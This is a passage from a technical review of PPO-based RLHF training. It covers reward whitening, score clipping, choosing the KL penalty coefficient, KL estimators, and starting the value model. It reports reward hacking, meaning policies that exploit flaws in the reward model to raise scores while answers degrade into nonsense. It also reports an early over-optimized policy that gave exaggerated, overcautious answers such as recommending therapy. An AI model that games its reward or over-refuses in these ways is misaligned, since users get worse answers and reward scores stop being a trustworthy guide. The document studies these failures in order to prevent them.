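Normalization gets harder when an answer has more than one score. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) trains a reward model to score each segment of an answer separately. According to the paper, most open PPO programs subtract one mean from the whole-answer score and divide by one standard deviation. Normalizing all segment scores with a single mean and standard deviation did not train a good model. The typical score depends on the segment's position in the answer, so the paper fits the mean and standard deviation as functions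 of position.

### Whitening the whole reward can shorten answers

Rearranging the formula for reward whitening gives

$$\tilde{r}_t = \frac{r_t}{d} + m\left(1 - \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

The first term divides the score and the KL penalty by the same number, $d$, which preserves their balance. The second term adds the same constant to every token's reward. *ppo norm* argues that neither term matters, because advantage whitening cancels the division by $d$ and the value model can learn to predict the constants added to the remaining tokens, which removes them from the advantages.

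Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, however, tested reward whitening on summarization, using a recipe that already whitens advantages. Reward whitening shortened the summaries and lowered their win rate, but win rates differed little at equal length. It did have an effect, contrary to the argument in *ppo norm*, but the effect seems to have been mainly on length.

The argument probably fails because it assumes that answer length is fixed. The value model can learn how many tokens a typical answer has left, but the policy determines when the answer ends. If every token carries a small penalty, an answer that ends earlier than predicted incurs less total penalty, and its final tokens get a higher advantage.

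Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues don't explain the shorter summaries, but a rough calculation suggests that such a charge could be large enough to matter. One of their sample summaries has a score of 4.5, and their answers can have up to 53 tokens. Imagine a batch in which every answer has 53 tokens and a score of 4.5, and ignore the KL penalty. The rewards are then 4.5 at the last token and 0 everywhere else, with a mean of 0.085 and a standard deviation of 0.612. Whitening changes each reward of 0 to

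$$\frac{0 - 0.085}{0.612} + 0.085 \approx -0.054$$

Whitening also enlarges the score, so the penalty is equivalent to about 0.033 per token in the score's original units. Stopping ten tokens earlier would be worth as much as raising the score by 0.33, roughly a fifth of the standard deviation of these reward models' scores. The incentive to stop early could be stronger in chat, where answers are longer. With 500 tokens and the same score of 4.5, the penalty per token is about 0.007 in the original units, but halving the length would reduce the total penalty by about 1.8.

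The constant can also have the opposite sign. If the average reward is negative, as it may be before the policy improves, whitening normally adds a small bonus at every token, which favors longer answers. The incentive can therefore reverse during a run.

The incentive to stop early also depends on how the program handles padding. The whitening function in the paper has no mask to mark which positions hold real tokens. If it runs over padded answers, it also applies the constant to the padding after the EOS token. If GAE then counts those positions, a short answer would receive the same total penalty as a long one, and the incentive would disappear. If the program resets the padding to zero before GAE, the incentive remains.

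*ppo norm* quotes the corresponding function from version 0.8.3 of TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training. That function calculates the mean and variance with a mask but still shifts every position, so the same question arises. The length incentive is therefore a plausible explanation, but it still needs checking against the rest of the summarization program.

It would also explain why the step could be harmless in OpenAI's 2019 code but not in the summarization recipe. The 2019 policy always wrote 24 tokens, so a constant penalty per token added up to the same total for every answer. In the summarization recipe, the policy can end its answer with an EOS token, so the total varies with the answer's length.

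### What whitening the advantages does

PPO whitens the advantages after combining the score with the KL penalty, so whitening doesn't change the balance between the two. It makes the size of the advantages independent of the reward model's units, and it also helps when the value model's predictions are consistently too low or too high. Suppose two answers of equal length score 1 and 3, there is no KL penalty, and an untrained value model predicts 0 for every token. With λ = 1, the advantages are 1 and 3, so PPO tries to make both answers more likely. After whitening they are −1 and 1, so PPO tries to make the better answer more likely and the other less likely.

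Whitening can also magnify noise. Once the policy has little left to learn from a set of prompts, most of the remaining differences between advantages may be random. If the standard deviation of the advantages has fallen to 0.05, whitening multiplies these differences by 20, so they influence the update as much as informative ones would.

A small minibatch makes the mean advantage unreliable. Zheng and colleagues normalize advantages within each minibatch of 32 answers, while Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues use a single minibatch of 512. Tokens from the same answer tend to have similar advantages, so the mean's reliability depends more on the number of answers than on the number of tokens. If all the tokens in an answer had the same advantage, the mean would typically be off by about 18% of a standard deviation with 32 answers and about 4% with 512.

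Advantage whitening is common, but there is little direct evidence that it helps when training chat models. Xu and colleagues found that it made PPO effective on programming problems but added little on chat. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues used it but did not test PPO without it. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which proposes an alternative to PPO, notes that TRL's PPO program whitens advantages and that TRL's developers claim this is important. It suggests that its own method might improve considerably with an equivalent step.

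A code example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) whitens advantages in its PPO loss for language models. It averages over every position without a mask, so anyone training on answers of different lengths would need to add one. For example, if half the positions are padding with an advantage of 0, the computed mean would be 0.2 instead of the true 0.4.

### What the Fudan group found when it clipped scores

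Zheng and colleagues scaled rewards by dividing them by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum, which made little difference to training. This may be because the runs seem to have had no KL penalty, since the paper describes its runs with a penalty separately and contrasts them with the scaling and clipping comparisons. Without a penalty, dividing every score by the same number mostly changes the size of the gradients, and an optimizer such as Adam largely cancels that change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that scaling alone won't prevent collapse, but it doesn't show what scaling does to a run with a KL penalty, where it would also shift the balance between score and penalty.

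Zheng and colleagues then normalized the scores and clipped them at different limits. Runs with tight limits were more stable than plain PPO, but only temporarily. With a limit of 0.3, for example, the training measurements kept rising, and the researchers concluded that the policy would still collapse with longer training.

If the scores followed a normal distribution, a limit of 0.3 standard deviations would clip about 76% of them to either 0.3 or −0.3. The clipped scores would then indicate little more than whether each answer beat the recent average. That average rises as the policy improves, so the policy can keep earning positive scores by outscoring its recent answers, even if it does so by exploiting the reward model. This may be why tight clipping delayed the collapse without removing its cause.

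Looser limits let the policy change more and reach higher scores later in training. But a higher score does not necessarily mean a better answer, so Zheng and colleagues could not use the scores to choose the best limit. They recommend combining a loose limit with another restraint on the policy, and they chose the KL penalty.

Strictly clipping the advantages had similar effects, but the right limit was harder to find. The researchers also tried combining several of these modifications with each other and with value-loss clipping. Changes to the advantages conflicted with value clipping, but two combinations converged. One used reward scaling with value clipping. The other normalized and clipped the scores and advantages, apparently together, and did not clip the value loss. The researchers therefore generally advised against mixing such modifications.

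PPO-max normalizes and clips the scores and also clips the value loss. Neither of the two combinations that converged did exactly this, so PPO-max doesn't follow directly from these results. It does avoid the conflict seen in them, because it doesn't modify the advantages. The advice against mixing modifications is broader than the evidence, since both successful combinations used more than one. PPO-max's stable run of 10,000 steps is better support for it, but that run also had a KL penalty and a pretrained value model, so it doesn't show that this way of treating the scores was necessary.

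### Fixed and moving limits on the score

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) helps explain when limiting the score works. Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of transforming scores before PPO uses them. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a learned reward model on preference data from UltraFeedback. The policy made one pass through the data with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, and its value model started from the reward model.

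They then compared the final policies with the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rates below include a correction for length. MT-Bench is a separate test of answers to two-turn questions, and higher scores are better.

| Treatment of the score | Win rate against SFT | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no PPO | 50.0% | 899 | 4.6 |
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
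| Normalized with running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Rescaled with running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

When the policy was trained on unmodified scores, its score kept rising while its win rate fell almost to zero. PPO-max's style of normalization and clipping did not prevent this. The clipping in the table is equivalent to PPO-max's formula with $\delta = 1$, apart from a shift and a change of scale.

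In another test, Fu and colleagues put a fixed ceiling on the score, such as 5.0, and lower ceilings reduced the over-optimization. Once an answer's score reaches a fixed ceiling, the policy gains nothing by pushing it higher. When the limits follow the running mean, the ceiling rises with the policy's scores.

Rescaling with the running minimum and maximum also uses moving statistics, but each new extreme score widens the range used as the divisor, so the same increase in the raw score adds less to the reward. The KL penalty then has more weight relative to the score, which may be why this method worked.

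The best method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the policy's answer with a reference answer to the same prompt, whose score is $S_{\text{ref}}$:

$$S_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma\left(S - S_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Fu and colleagues reward the policy with the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer its answer to a reference answer. Raising the gap between the two answers' scores from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004, so the policy gains little by drifting further from the reference model to get an even higher score. They also found that the value model trained more steadily, because its targets no longer included very large rewards. A single reference answer per prompt was enough.

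The KL penalty in the plain PPO run was probably too weak, since that run did very badly and increasing β from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. PAR may therefore have done better partly because it balanced the score and the penalty better. The comparison in the table used one small model and one final checkpoint per method, though Fu and colleagues also found that PAR improved on unchanged scores in PPO runs with other models on HH-RLHF. The experiment is strong evidence that running normalization can't compensate for a weak KL penalty, but it doesn't show that normalization harms a run with a suitable β.

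### Which disagreements are real?

The Fudan advice to normalize scores is compatible with the poor results of reward whitening on summarization because the two steps are different, though both could be called normalizing the reward. Score normalization changes the effective β and adds nothing to the tokens before the last, while reward whitening preserves the balance between the score and the KL penalty and adds a constant to every token.

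The recipes disagree about combining changes to the advantages with value clipping. Zheng and colleagues found that the two conflicted, but Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues used both in their standard summarization configuration and got good results at the two larger model sizes. This may be because the latter whitened advantages without clipping them, while Zheng and colleagues' tests also involved clipping advantages. The scale of the scores may matter too, since a value-clipping range of 0.2 is narrow if scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, and less so if they are normalized to 1. No published ablation separates these explanations, so a developer who changes how scores are scaled should retune the value-clipping range as well as β.

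## How strongly should training hold the model to its starting point?

The published recipes differ on how large the KL penalty's coefficient β should be. Anthropic used 0.001 for an early chat assistant and suspected the penalty was unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and considered the penalty critical to stable training. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues also fixed β at 0.05, and two of their smallest models still learned to write nonsense. OpenAI adjusted β during training in some of its 2019 experiments.

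### Why Anthropic's penalty hardly mattered

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) subtracts the KL divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β of 0.001, from each answer's score. The researchers write that this "likely has a very minor impact", because the divergence typically stayed below 100. A divergence of 100 lowers the score by only 0.1 points, and a gap of 0.1 points corresponds to a person preferring the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time. With a β of 0.05, the same divergence would lower the score by 5 points.

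Zheng and colleagues report that Anthropic found no significant effect from the penalty. This slightly overstates the finding, because Anthropic's researchers inferred the small effect from the size of the penalty rather than by comparing runs with and without it.

The rough square-root relationship that Anthropic found between score and divergence helps explain how quickly a small β stops mattering. The Anthropic researchers suggest that it arises because the policy changes only slightly during training. Doubling a small change doubles the gain in score, but it quadruples the KL divergence, which is smallest when the two models are identical and therefore grows with the square of the change. If the score gain is $a\sqrt{D}$ at divergence $D$, the policy maximizes

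$$a\sqrt{D} - \beta D, \qquad \text{which peaks at} \qquad D^* = \left(\frac{a}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.5, so that a divergence of 100 brings 5 points. With a β of 0.05, the policy gains nothing by going beyond a divergence of 25. With a β of 0.001, that limit is 62,500, and any realistic run would end long before reaching it. The formula is only a rough guide, because the square-root relationship surely breaks down before then, and Zheng and colleagues found it weak in their smaller models. Still, it shows that dividing β by 50 can increase the divergence at which the policy settles by a factor of much more than 50.

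Anthropic could probably use a weak penalty because it had stronger reward models. Its largest had 52 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion at Fudan. To test how far training could rely on these models, Anthropic split its comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, then trained policies against one and checked them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first, a sign that the policy was exploiting the first. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually did badly when the 52-billion-parameter model scored them, and the smaller policies were harder to stabilize.

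Anthropic's earlier policies were over-optimized and gave exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Anthropic partly solved this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. It also collected human comparisons of answers from its latest policies and retrained the reward model on them. Retraining makes the reward model more reliable on the kinds of answers the policy has moved toward, whereas a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. A group with a fixed set of comparisons and no budget for more has a stronger reason to use a large β.

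### What happened when the Fudan group varied the restraint

Zheng and colleagues compared several values of β, the weight on the KL penalty, and found that the weaker the penalty, the higher the score and the further the policy moved from the reference model. This follows from the reward formula, so the result mainly confirms that β controls the drift. The comparison consists of training curves without human judgments, so it doesn't show which weight gives the best answers.

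The stronger evidence comes from long runs. Clipping the scores only delayed the collapse, but with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.05, measured drift came back under control later in training. Of the restraints tested, only the KL penalty and a well-tuned entropy bonus kept training stable for long.

They also found that answers could improve significantly while the divergence stayed close to zero. A strong penalty can allow a large change in behavior as long as the SFT model can already produce the desired answers. Suppose the SFT model refuses a harmful request 5% of the time, the trained policy refuses it 95% of the time, and the wording of refusals and other answers stays the same. The divergence for the whole answer is then 0.9 × log 19, or about 2.65. With a β of 0.05, the penalty is only 0.13 points.

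Every run fluctuated at the start, whatever the weight of the penalty. The fluctuations disappeared only when the researchers computed PPO's probability ratios against the reference model. They describe this as equivalent to an infinitely large buffer of old answers.

Used alone, this change caused only some fluctuations late in training, not the serious harm expected from ratios that no longer correct for how the policy has changed since it sampled the answers. Combined with the KL penalty, it made training steadier than with the penalty alone but lowered the final performance.

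Ratio clipping probably explains both effects. In ordinary PPO, the clipping limit moves with every new batch, so a token's probability can keep rising. With the reference model in the ratio and a clipping range of 0.2, the limit stays at 1.2 times the reference model's probability for the whole run. This would hold back useful changes as well as harmful ones. The researchers hoped to get the same steadiness without the loss in performance, but had not found a way to do so.

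### Why an entropy bonus is harder to tune

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across possible tokens. Rewarding entropy should prevent the policy from settling on a few patterns, and the KL penalty already contains such a bonus:

$$-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,H(\pi_\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

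$H$ is the entropy. The second term rewards the policy for writing text to which the reference model assigns high probability. A plain entropy bonus drops this term, so it doesn't distinguish sensible alternatives from random tokens. It is largest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, which would produce gibberish.

Zheng and colleagues ran into this problem. Because the entropy bonus enters the loss with a negative sign, training tends to push the entropy as high as it can. They added the bonus to a configuration that normally converged, giving it a weight of 0.01 and clipping it at a threshold. Changing the threshold by 10% made training fail. Even with the right threshold, they saw no obvious advantage over the KL penalty, and they recommended the penalty instead. They tested one model size and did not try to adjust the threshold automatically, but a setting this sensitive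 is a poor choice when each failed run is expensive.

### When a fixed coefficient fails

In the summarization experiments, a β of 0.05 did not guarantee stability. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues had two 1B runs that over-optimized, reaching KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Reward rose in both runs, even after subtracting the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human references less than 20% of the time. The summaries contained long strings of words without spaces, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

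The penalty was large in these runs. It subtracted 2.5 points from the reward at a divergence of 50 and 4.25 points at a divergence of 85. The reward still rose, so the scores must have risen by more than the penalty. The standard deviation of the 1B reward models' scores on validation data was about 1.7, so the scores rose by at least 1.5 and 2.6 standard deviations. As Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues point out, the optimization worked as intended, since PPO found a policy with a higher reward.

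A fixed β sets how much divergence a one-point gain in score can offset. At 0.05, that is up to 20 units, whether the gain comes from a better summary or from a flaw in the reward model. The same β can therefore work well with a good reward model and badly with a weak one. The 1B reward models were the least accurate of the three sizes and disagreed with GPT-3.5 more often than they agreed.

A larger β might have prevented the worst of this. With β at 0.1, the two policies would have needed score gains of more than 5 and 8.5 points to outweigh the penalty. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues did not report runs with a larger β, and a stronger penalty wouldn't make the reward model better at scoring summaries. It would only keep the policy closer to the SFT model, which is safer when the scores are unreliable. The two runs differed from the other 1B runs only in the random seed, so one successful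 run with a given β is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

### Adjusting the coefficient toward a target

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the OpenAI researchers chose how far the policy should move from its starting point and let a controller find β:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{D_t - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

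Here $D_t$ is the measured KL divergence and $e_t$ is the relative error, clipped to ±20%. β increases when the policy has moved too far and decreases when it has stayed closer than necessary.

One of the 2019 experiments had a target of 8 nats, the unit for divergence computed with natural logarithms. Suppose β is 0.05 and the program measures a divergence of 9. The error is (9 − 8)/8, or 0.125, so β rises to 0.05 × 1.0125, or about 0.0506. If the divergence were 12, the error would be 0.5, but clipping would reduce it to 0.2, and β would rise to 0.051.

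The controller can change β by at most 2% per step, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps. This limit prevents one noisy measurement from disrupting training, but makes the controller slow to react. In the GPT-2 XL run by Huang, Liu and von Werra, the divergence reached 17.5 against a target of 6. The relative error was about 1.9, but the controller could still raise β by only 2% per step.

A target distance has an advantage over a fixed β when the developer changes reward models. If a new reward model gives scores ten times as large, the controller can restore the same distance by raising β tenfold over at least 117 steps. The controller would also have worked against the drift in the two failed 1B runs, though with a reward model that poor, even a small move might have been in the wrong direction.

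Someone still has to choose the target divergence. The 2019 OpenAI team studied this choice on an artificial task where a sentiment classifier replaced human judges, so they knew the true reward and could calculate the highest possible reward at each divergence. Allowing more divergence raised the reward but made the text less natural. In their style tasks, they asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. The right target therefore depends on what the reward model leaves out, and may differ between tasks.

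### Why the published coefficients are not comparable

The gap between 0.001 and 0.05 may be smaller than it looks, because the same β can have different effects in different programs. For example, dividing the scores by their standard deviation changes the effective β. Answer length also matters, because each answer gets one score but is penalized at every token.

If the policy diverges from the reference model by an average of 0.1 nats per token, the total divergence is 5.3 nats for a 53-token summary, the limit in the summarization recipe, and 50 nats for a 500-token chat answer.

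| Answer length | Total divergence | Penalty with β = 0.05 | Penalty with β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 tokens | 5.3 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 500 tokens | 50 | 2.50 | 0.05 |

The chat answer's penalty is more than nine times as large for the same change per token. Lowering β to 0.0053 would reduce that penalty to 0.27. Adjusted for length, the summarization recipe's β of 0.05 is about five times as strict as Anthropic's 0.001 on 500-token answers, rather than fifty times. Length can't explain the disagreement between Anthropic and the Fudan group in the same way, because both trained chat models.

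The comparison assumes that the policy must change tokens throughout the answer to raise its score. If changing the opening sentence is enough, as with a refusal, the total divergence and the penalty may be about the same at both lengths.

A reported divergence is also hard to interpret without the response length. A failed 1B run had a divergence of 50 nats over at most 53 tokens, or at least 0.94 per token. Anthropic's figure of less than 100 nats would be less than 0.2 per token over 500 tokens. A controller target of eight nats has the same weakness, since it works out to 0.33 per token for the 24-token continuations of 2019 but only 0.016 for a 500-token answer.

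### How the program estimates the divergence

An exact KL divergence at one position would require comparing the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Most programs estimate it from the token that the policy actually chose. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines two common estimates, K1 and K3. With $q_t = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, they are

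$$\text{K1} = -\log q_t, \qquad \text{K3} = q_t - 1 - \log q_t$$

K1 is the difference in log-probabilities that OpenAI used in 2019. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 while the reference model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. K1 is 0.405 for the first token and −0.134 for the second. K3 is 0.072 for the first and 0.009 for the second, so it varies less here, and it is never negative. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average to the true divergence of 0.028.

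However, estimates with the same average can still train the model differently. The study compares adding each estimate to the reward, as the PPO recipes do, with adding it directly to the loss, which the later algorithm GRPO made popular. The table shows the results when the policy trains on its own latest answers.

| Estimate | Added to the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable | Incorrect gradient, unstable |
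| K3 | Incorrect gradient, collapsed | Incorrect gradient, stable |

Changing the policy affects the average penalty in two ways. It changes how often the policy chooses each token, and it changes the penalty estimate for a given token. A penalty in the reward accounts for only the first effect, and a penalty in the loss accounts for only the second. With K1, the second effect averages to zero, so putting K1 in the reward loses nothing. Putting K1 in the loss adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference model on average, whatever the value of β. K3 in the loss does pull the policy back, but its gradient is not that of the intended penalty.

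These results support the formula in the PPO recipes, which puts K1 in the reward. They also show that copying a β from a program that estimates the divergence differently, or applies the penalty in a different place, can change what the penalty does, even if the logged divergence looks the same.

Some differences are only notational. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) multiplies the score by 1 − β and the divergence by β. Dividing both by 1 − β gives the usual form with a coefficient of β/(1 − β). A β of 0.05 hardly changes, but 0.5 becomes 1. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) writes the coefficient as 1/β, so a smaller β means a stronger penalty. In one of its experiments, coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty, so the researchers used 10, which is 200 times the Fudan value, though the reward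 was different.

Comparing runs that ended up equally far from the initial model is fairer. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes the common practice of looking for the method with the highest reward at a given KL distance. If answers differ in length, developers should also report the divergence per token. Because a reward can be misleading, people or an independent judge should assess the answers at each distance.

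### Is the KL penalty still standard?

The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a KL penalty against a reference model, often the SFT model, as typical of RLHF. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats optimization with this penalty as the mathematical core of RLHF. These descriptions are good evidence that the penalty is common practice, but they don't show how large its coefficient, β, should be.

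Developers vary the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a fixed, instruction-tuned reference as the most common choice but notes that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also serve. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) takes this approach over several rounds of RLHF, using the SFT model as the reference in the first round and the previous round's model in each later round. Like a moving-average reference, this allows the policy to drift further from the SFT model over time. If each of three rounds ends 10 nats from its own reference, none of those figures gives the final model's total distance from the SFT model.

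The penalty coefficient can also be zero. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes an alternative to PPO, used 0.05 with one pair of chat and reward models and 0 with another. Even the same researchers, then, may not reuse a coefficient with a different reward model. The two configurations don't show whether the penalty helped, because the datasets and several other settings also changed.

Another response is to vary β between examples. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a version of DPO that sets β separately for each pair of answers. It estimates how a model trained with a different β would behave by mixing the current policy's logits with the reference model's, which avoids training another model. Moving the mixture towards the reference model imitates a larger β. This doesn't directly show how to set β in PPO, but it addresses the same weakness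 of a single fixed value.

Fu and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of the penalty's strength in PPO and found that a higher β improved the win rate of a small Gemma policy. This supports the Fudan group's view that a small model with an imperfect reward model needs a substantial penalty. It does not contradict Anthropic's experience with a much larger reward model. None of these studies varied β and reward model size together, which would separate the two explanations.

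## How should the value model be started and trained?

The value model determines how PPO divides the credit for an answer among its tokens, but doesn't change which policy is optimal. Most recipes start it as a copy of the reward model, which already has the right form because it reads a prompt and an answer and produces a number at every position. However, the reward model was trained only on finished answers, and the value model must also make predictions for unfinished ones.

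For an unfinished answer, the value model should predict the average reward over all the ways the policy might complete it. The reward model isn't trained to predict this average. When the value model is initialized from the reward model, its first predictions are the reward model's outputs before the EOS token, which are almost always negative and aren't valid scores.

### What a copied reward model predicts at first

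The summary ending in "leave me alone?", which scored 0.65, shows how large the initial errors can be. The table uses the reward model's outputs before the EOS token as the value predictions, with λ = 0.95 and the KL penalty left out. The last column shows the advantages if the value model instead predicted 0 everywhere.

| Token | Prediction just before it | Surprise | Advantage | Advantage with predictions of 0 |
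|---|---|---|---|---|
| me | −4.63 | 0.70 | 4.91 | 0.56 |
| alone | −3.93 | 2.10 | 4.44 | 0.59 |
| ? | −1.83 | 2.07 | 2.46 | 0.62 |
| EOS | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

A value model that predicted a score of about 0.65 at every token would give every token an advantage near 0. The copied reward model gives "me" an advantage of 4.91, far more than the score of the whole answer. On this answer, predicting 0 everywhere would be a much better start. Whitening the advantages removes the error shared by all tokens in the batch, but not the differences in error between tokens.

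Starting the value model as a copy of the reward model can be a good choice, because the reward model's internal layers have learned to tell good answers from bad ones. The value model then mainly has to learn to make that distinction earlier in the answer. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues describe the trained value model as effectively a reward model for individual tokens.

### Starting from zero or from the SFT model

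OpenAI's 2019 program took a simpler approach, using an extra output layer on the policy instead of a separate value model. According to Huang, Liu and von Werra, the program set this layer's weights and bias to 0, so its first prediction was 0 for every token. The reward model's output layer started with small random weights.

Starting at zero suited that program for two reasons. First, 0 was about right on average, because OpenAI had normalized the scores so that samples from the pretrained model averaged 0, and the policy started from that model. Second, with zero weights, the first update from the value loss could change only the new output layer, not the layers shared with the policy. The prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last layer, so when all the weights are 0, changing those numbers doesn't affect the prediction.

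A value model copied from the reward model lacks both properties, but it has already been trained on human preferences. A third option is to copy the SFT model and add an output layer with random weights. This copy can process language well but hasn't been trained to judge answers. This option is also available when there is no reward model to copy, as in programming tasks where test cases supply the reward.

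Zheng and colleagues compared this start with a copy of the reward model. The choice affected numerical stability early in training, but both converged to similar results. The researchers concluded that the value model can learn what it needs during PPO itself.

The researchers ran the SFT start as a variation on PPO-max, which normally trains the value model before updating the policy, but they don't say whether the SFT version kept this step. If it did, the two value models being compared may have become similar before PPO began, and the result would be weaker evidence about starting PPO directly from either one.

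### Training the value model before the policy

PPO normally trains the policy and the value model at the same time. With pretraining, the value model first learns to predict the rewards from each token onwards, using scored answers sampled from a fixed policy, and only then does the policy start learning. Since the policy doesn't change during pretraining, the same answers can be reused for several passes without becoming outdated.

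Zheng and colleagues tested pretraining the value model with plain PPO and concluded that it made training more stable by improving the advantage estimates. They interpreted the usual fluctuations at the start of a run as a sign that training is mostly correcting the value model, while the policy updates have no consistent direction.

This also explains why they prefer pretraining the value model to warming up the learning rate. A warmup makes the policy's first steps smaller, but it also slows the value model, so the policy trains on poor advantage estimates for longer. Pretraining lets the value model learn at full speed while the policy stays fixed.

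The value model's pretraining loss should level off well above zero. If the policy's answers to a prompt have scores with a standard deviation of 1, even a perfect value model can predict only their average before the first token, so its mean squared error there will be 1. A developer can hold back some answers and stop pretraining when the error on them stops falling, since further training would only fit the value model more closely to the answers it has already seen.

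The Fudan group's evidence for pretraining the value model consists of training curves from plain PPO, the kind of setup that collapsed in its longer runs. The curves support a steadier start but don't show that people preferred the resulting answers. The benefit may also fade, because the pretrained value model has learned to predict the SFT model's rewards and must adapt as the policy improves. The group tested the SFT start on PPO-max instead of plain PPO, so the two results can't be used to rank all the options.

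### Does a good start reduce drift?

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues make a stronger claim for starting the value model as a copy of the reward model. They write that this can greatly improve the policy's first gradients and reduce both drift over the rest of training and the loss of other abilities that often comes with it. They didn't test the claim by running their summarization recipe with a value model started another way.

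Earlier work by Noukhovitch proposed resetting the policy at intervals during training by replacing its parameters with a moving average of their past values. The average is then reset to the initial model. On a small translation task, a film-review sentiment task and a technical question-answering chatbot built on LLaMA-7B, the resets gave a better combination of reward and drift than the methods they were compared with.

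The main comparison there is between training with and without resets, so it is at best indirect evidence for copying the reward model. A connection is plausible because, if the value model keeps what it has learned when the policy returns to an earlier state, the policy restarts with much better advantage estimates than it had the first time. But that value model has already been trained during PPO, whereas a copied reward model has never learned to make predictions for unfinished answers. Keeping the value model is therefore more like the Fudan pretraining than a plain copy.

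The Fudan comparison gives the claim little support, since starting the value model from the reward model or from the SFT model led to similar results. The two 1B summarization runs that over-optimized badly had value models copied from their reward models, so a warm start can't prevent severe drift when the reward model is poor. It may still prevent some wasted movement in the first updates, and the Fudan pretraining curves do support this smaller benefit.

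### How fast the value model learns

The recipes also differ in how they train the value model once PPO has begun. Zheng and colleagues gave the value model a learning rate about 3.3 times the policy's, which lets its predictions adjust faster than the policy changes. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues used the same rate for both models and multiplied the value loss by 0.1.

Adam largely cancels that multiplier's effect on gradient size, so the value model doesn't learn ten times more slowly. The exception is parameters whose gradient is close to Adam's constant $\varepsilon$, here $10^{-5}$. With a steady gradient of $10^{-4}$, the update would be 91% of the learning rate without the multiplier and 50% with it. The multiplier matters more in a program like OpenAI's 2019 one, where the policy and the value predictions share most of their layers, because it determines how strongly the value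 loss affects those layers.

Value clipping can slow the value model's learning much more. For each token, the loss is the larger of two squared errors, one for the current prediction and one for that prediction clipped to a range around the old one. In the three-token example, the old prediction for the first token was 1.0, and the rewards from that token onwards sum to 1.97. A clipping range of 0.2 keeps the clipped prediction between 0.8 and 1.2.

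If an update raises the prediction to 1.3, the ordinary squared error is 0.45 and the clipped one is 0.59. The loss is the larger of the two, here the clipped error, which stays constant as the prediction rises further, so the token stops contributing to the update. If an update instead lowers the prediction to 0.7, the ordinary error is 1.61 and the clipped one is 1.37. The loss is then the ordinary error, and training pushes the prediction back up. Clipping therefore stops training from pushing the prediction more than 0.2 toward the target but still lets it correct a move away from the target.

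The old predictions are recomputed for each new batch, so the value model can continue from where it stopped. Going from 1.0 to 1.97 takes about five batches. A copied reward model that predicts −4.63 when the outcome is 0.65 has to move 5.28, which takes about 27. These figures are rough because a large update can overshoot the limit, and training on one token also changes the predictions for others. The delay is short in a summarization run of about 1,950 batches, but it could take up a noticeable part of a short chat run. In that case, it would make sense to leave value clipping off while pretraining the value model.

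According to Huang, Liu and von Werra, OpenAI's 2019 code clips the value loss, as its original PPO code did. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues kept the clipping, with a range of 0.2, and PPO-max also includes it. Most of these groups were either reproducing OpenAI's code or assembling a stable configuration, and none of them reports a language-model run in which only value clipping changed. Zheng and colleagues varied the clipping threshold, but they also changed how scores and advantages were handled, and value clipping conflicted with the changes to the advantages.

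The clearest isolated test of value clipping is still the one by Andrychowicz and colleagues on simulated robots, where it hurt performance at every threshold. Those value models started from scratch and their predictions had to change a lot, so limiting the change in each update was likely to do harm. Clipping would do less harm to a value model that starts close to the right predictions, but whether it would help is an open question. It remains in the recipes mainly because it was in the original code.

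### What λ changes

A poor value model does more damage at some values of λ than at others. With a discount γ of 1, the formula for the advantage can be rearranged into three parts:
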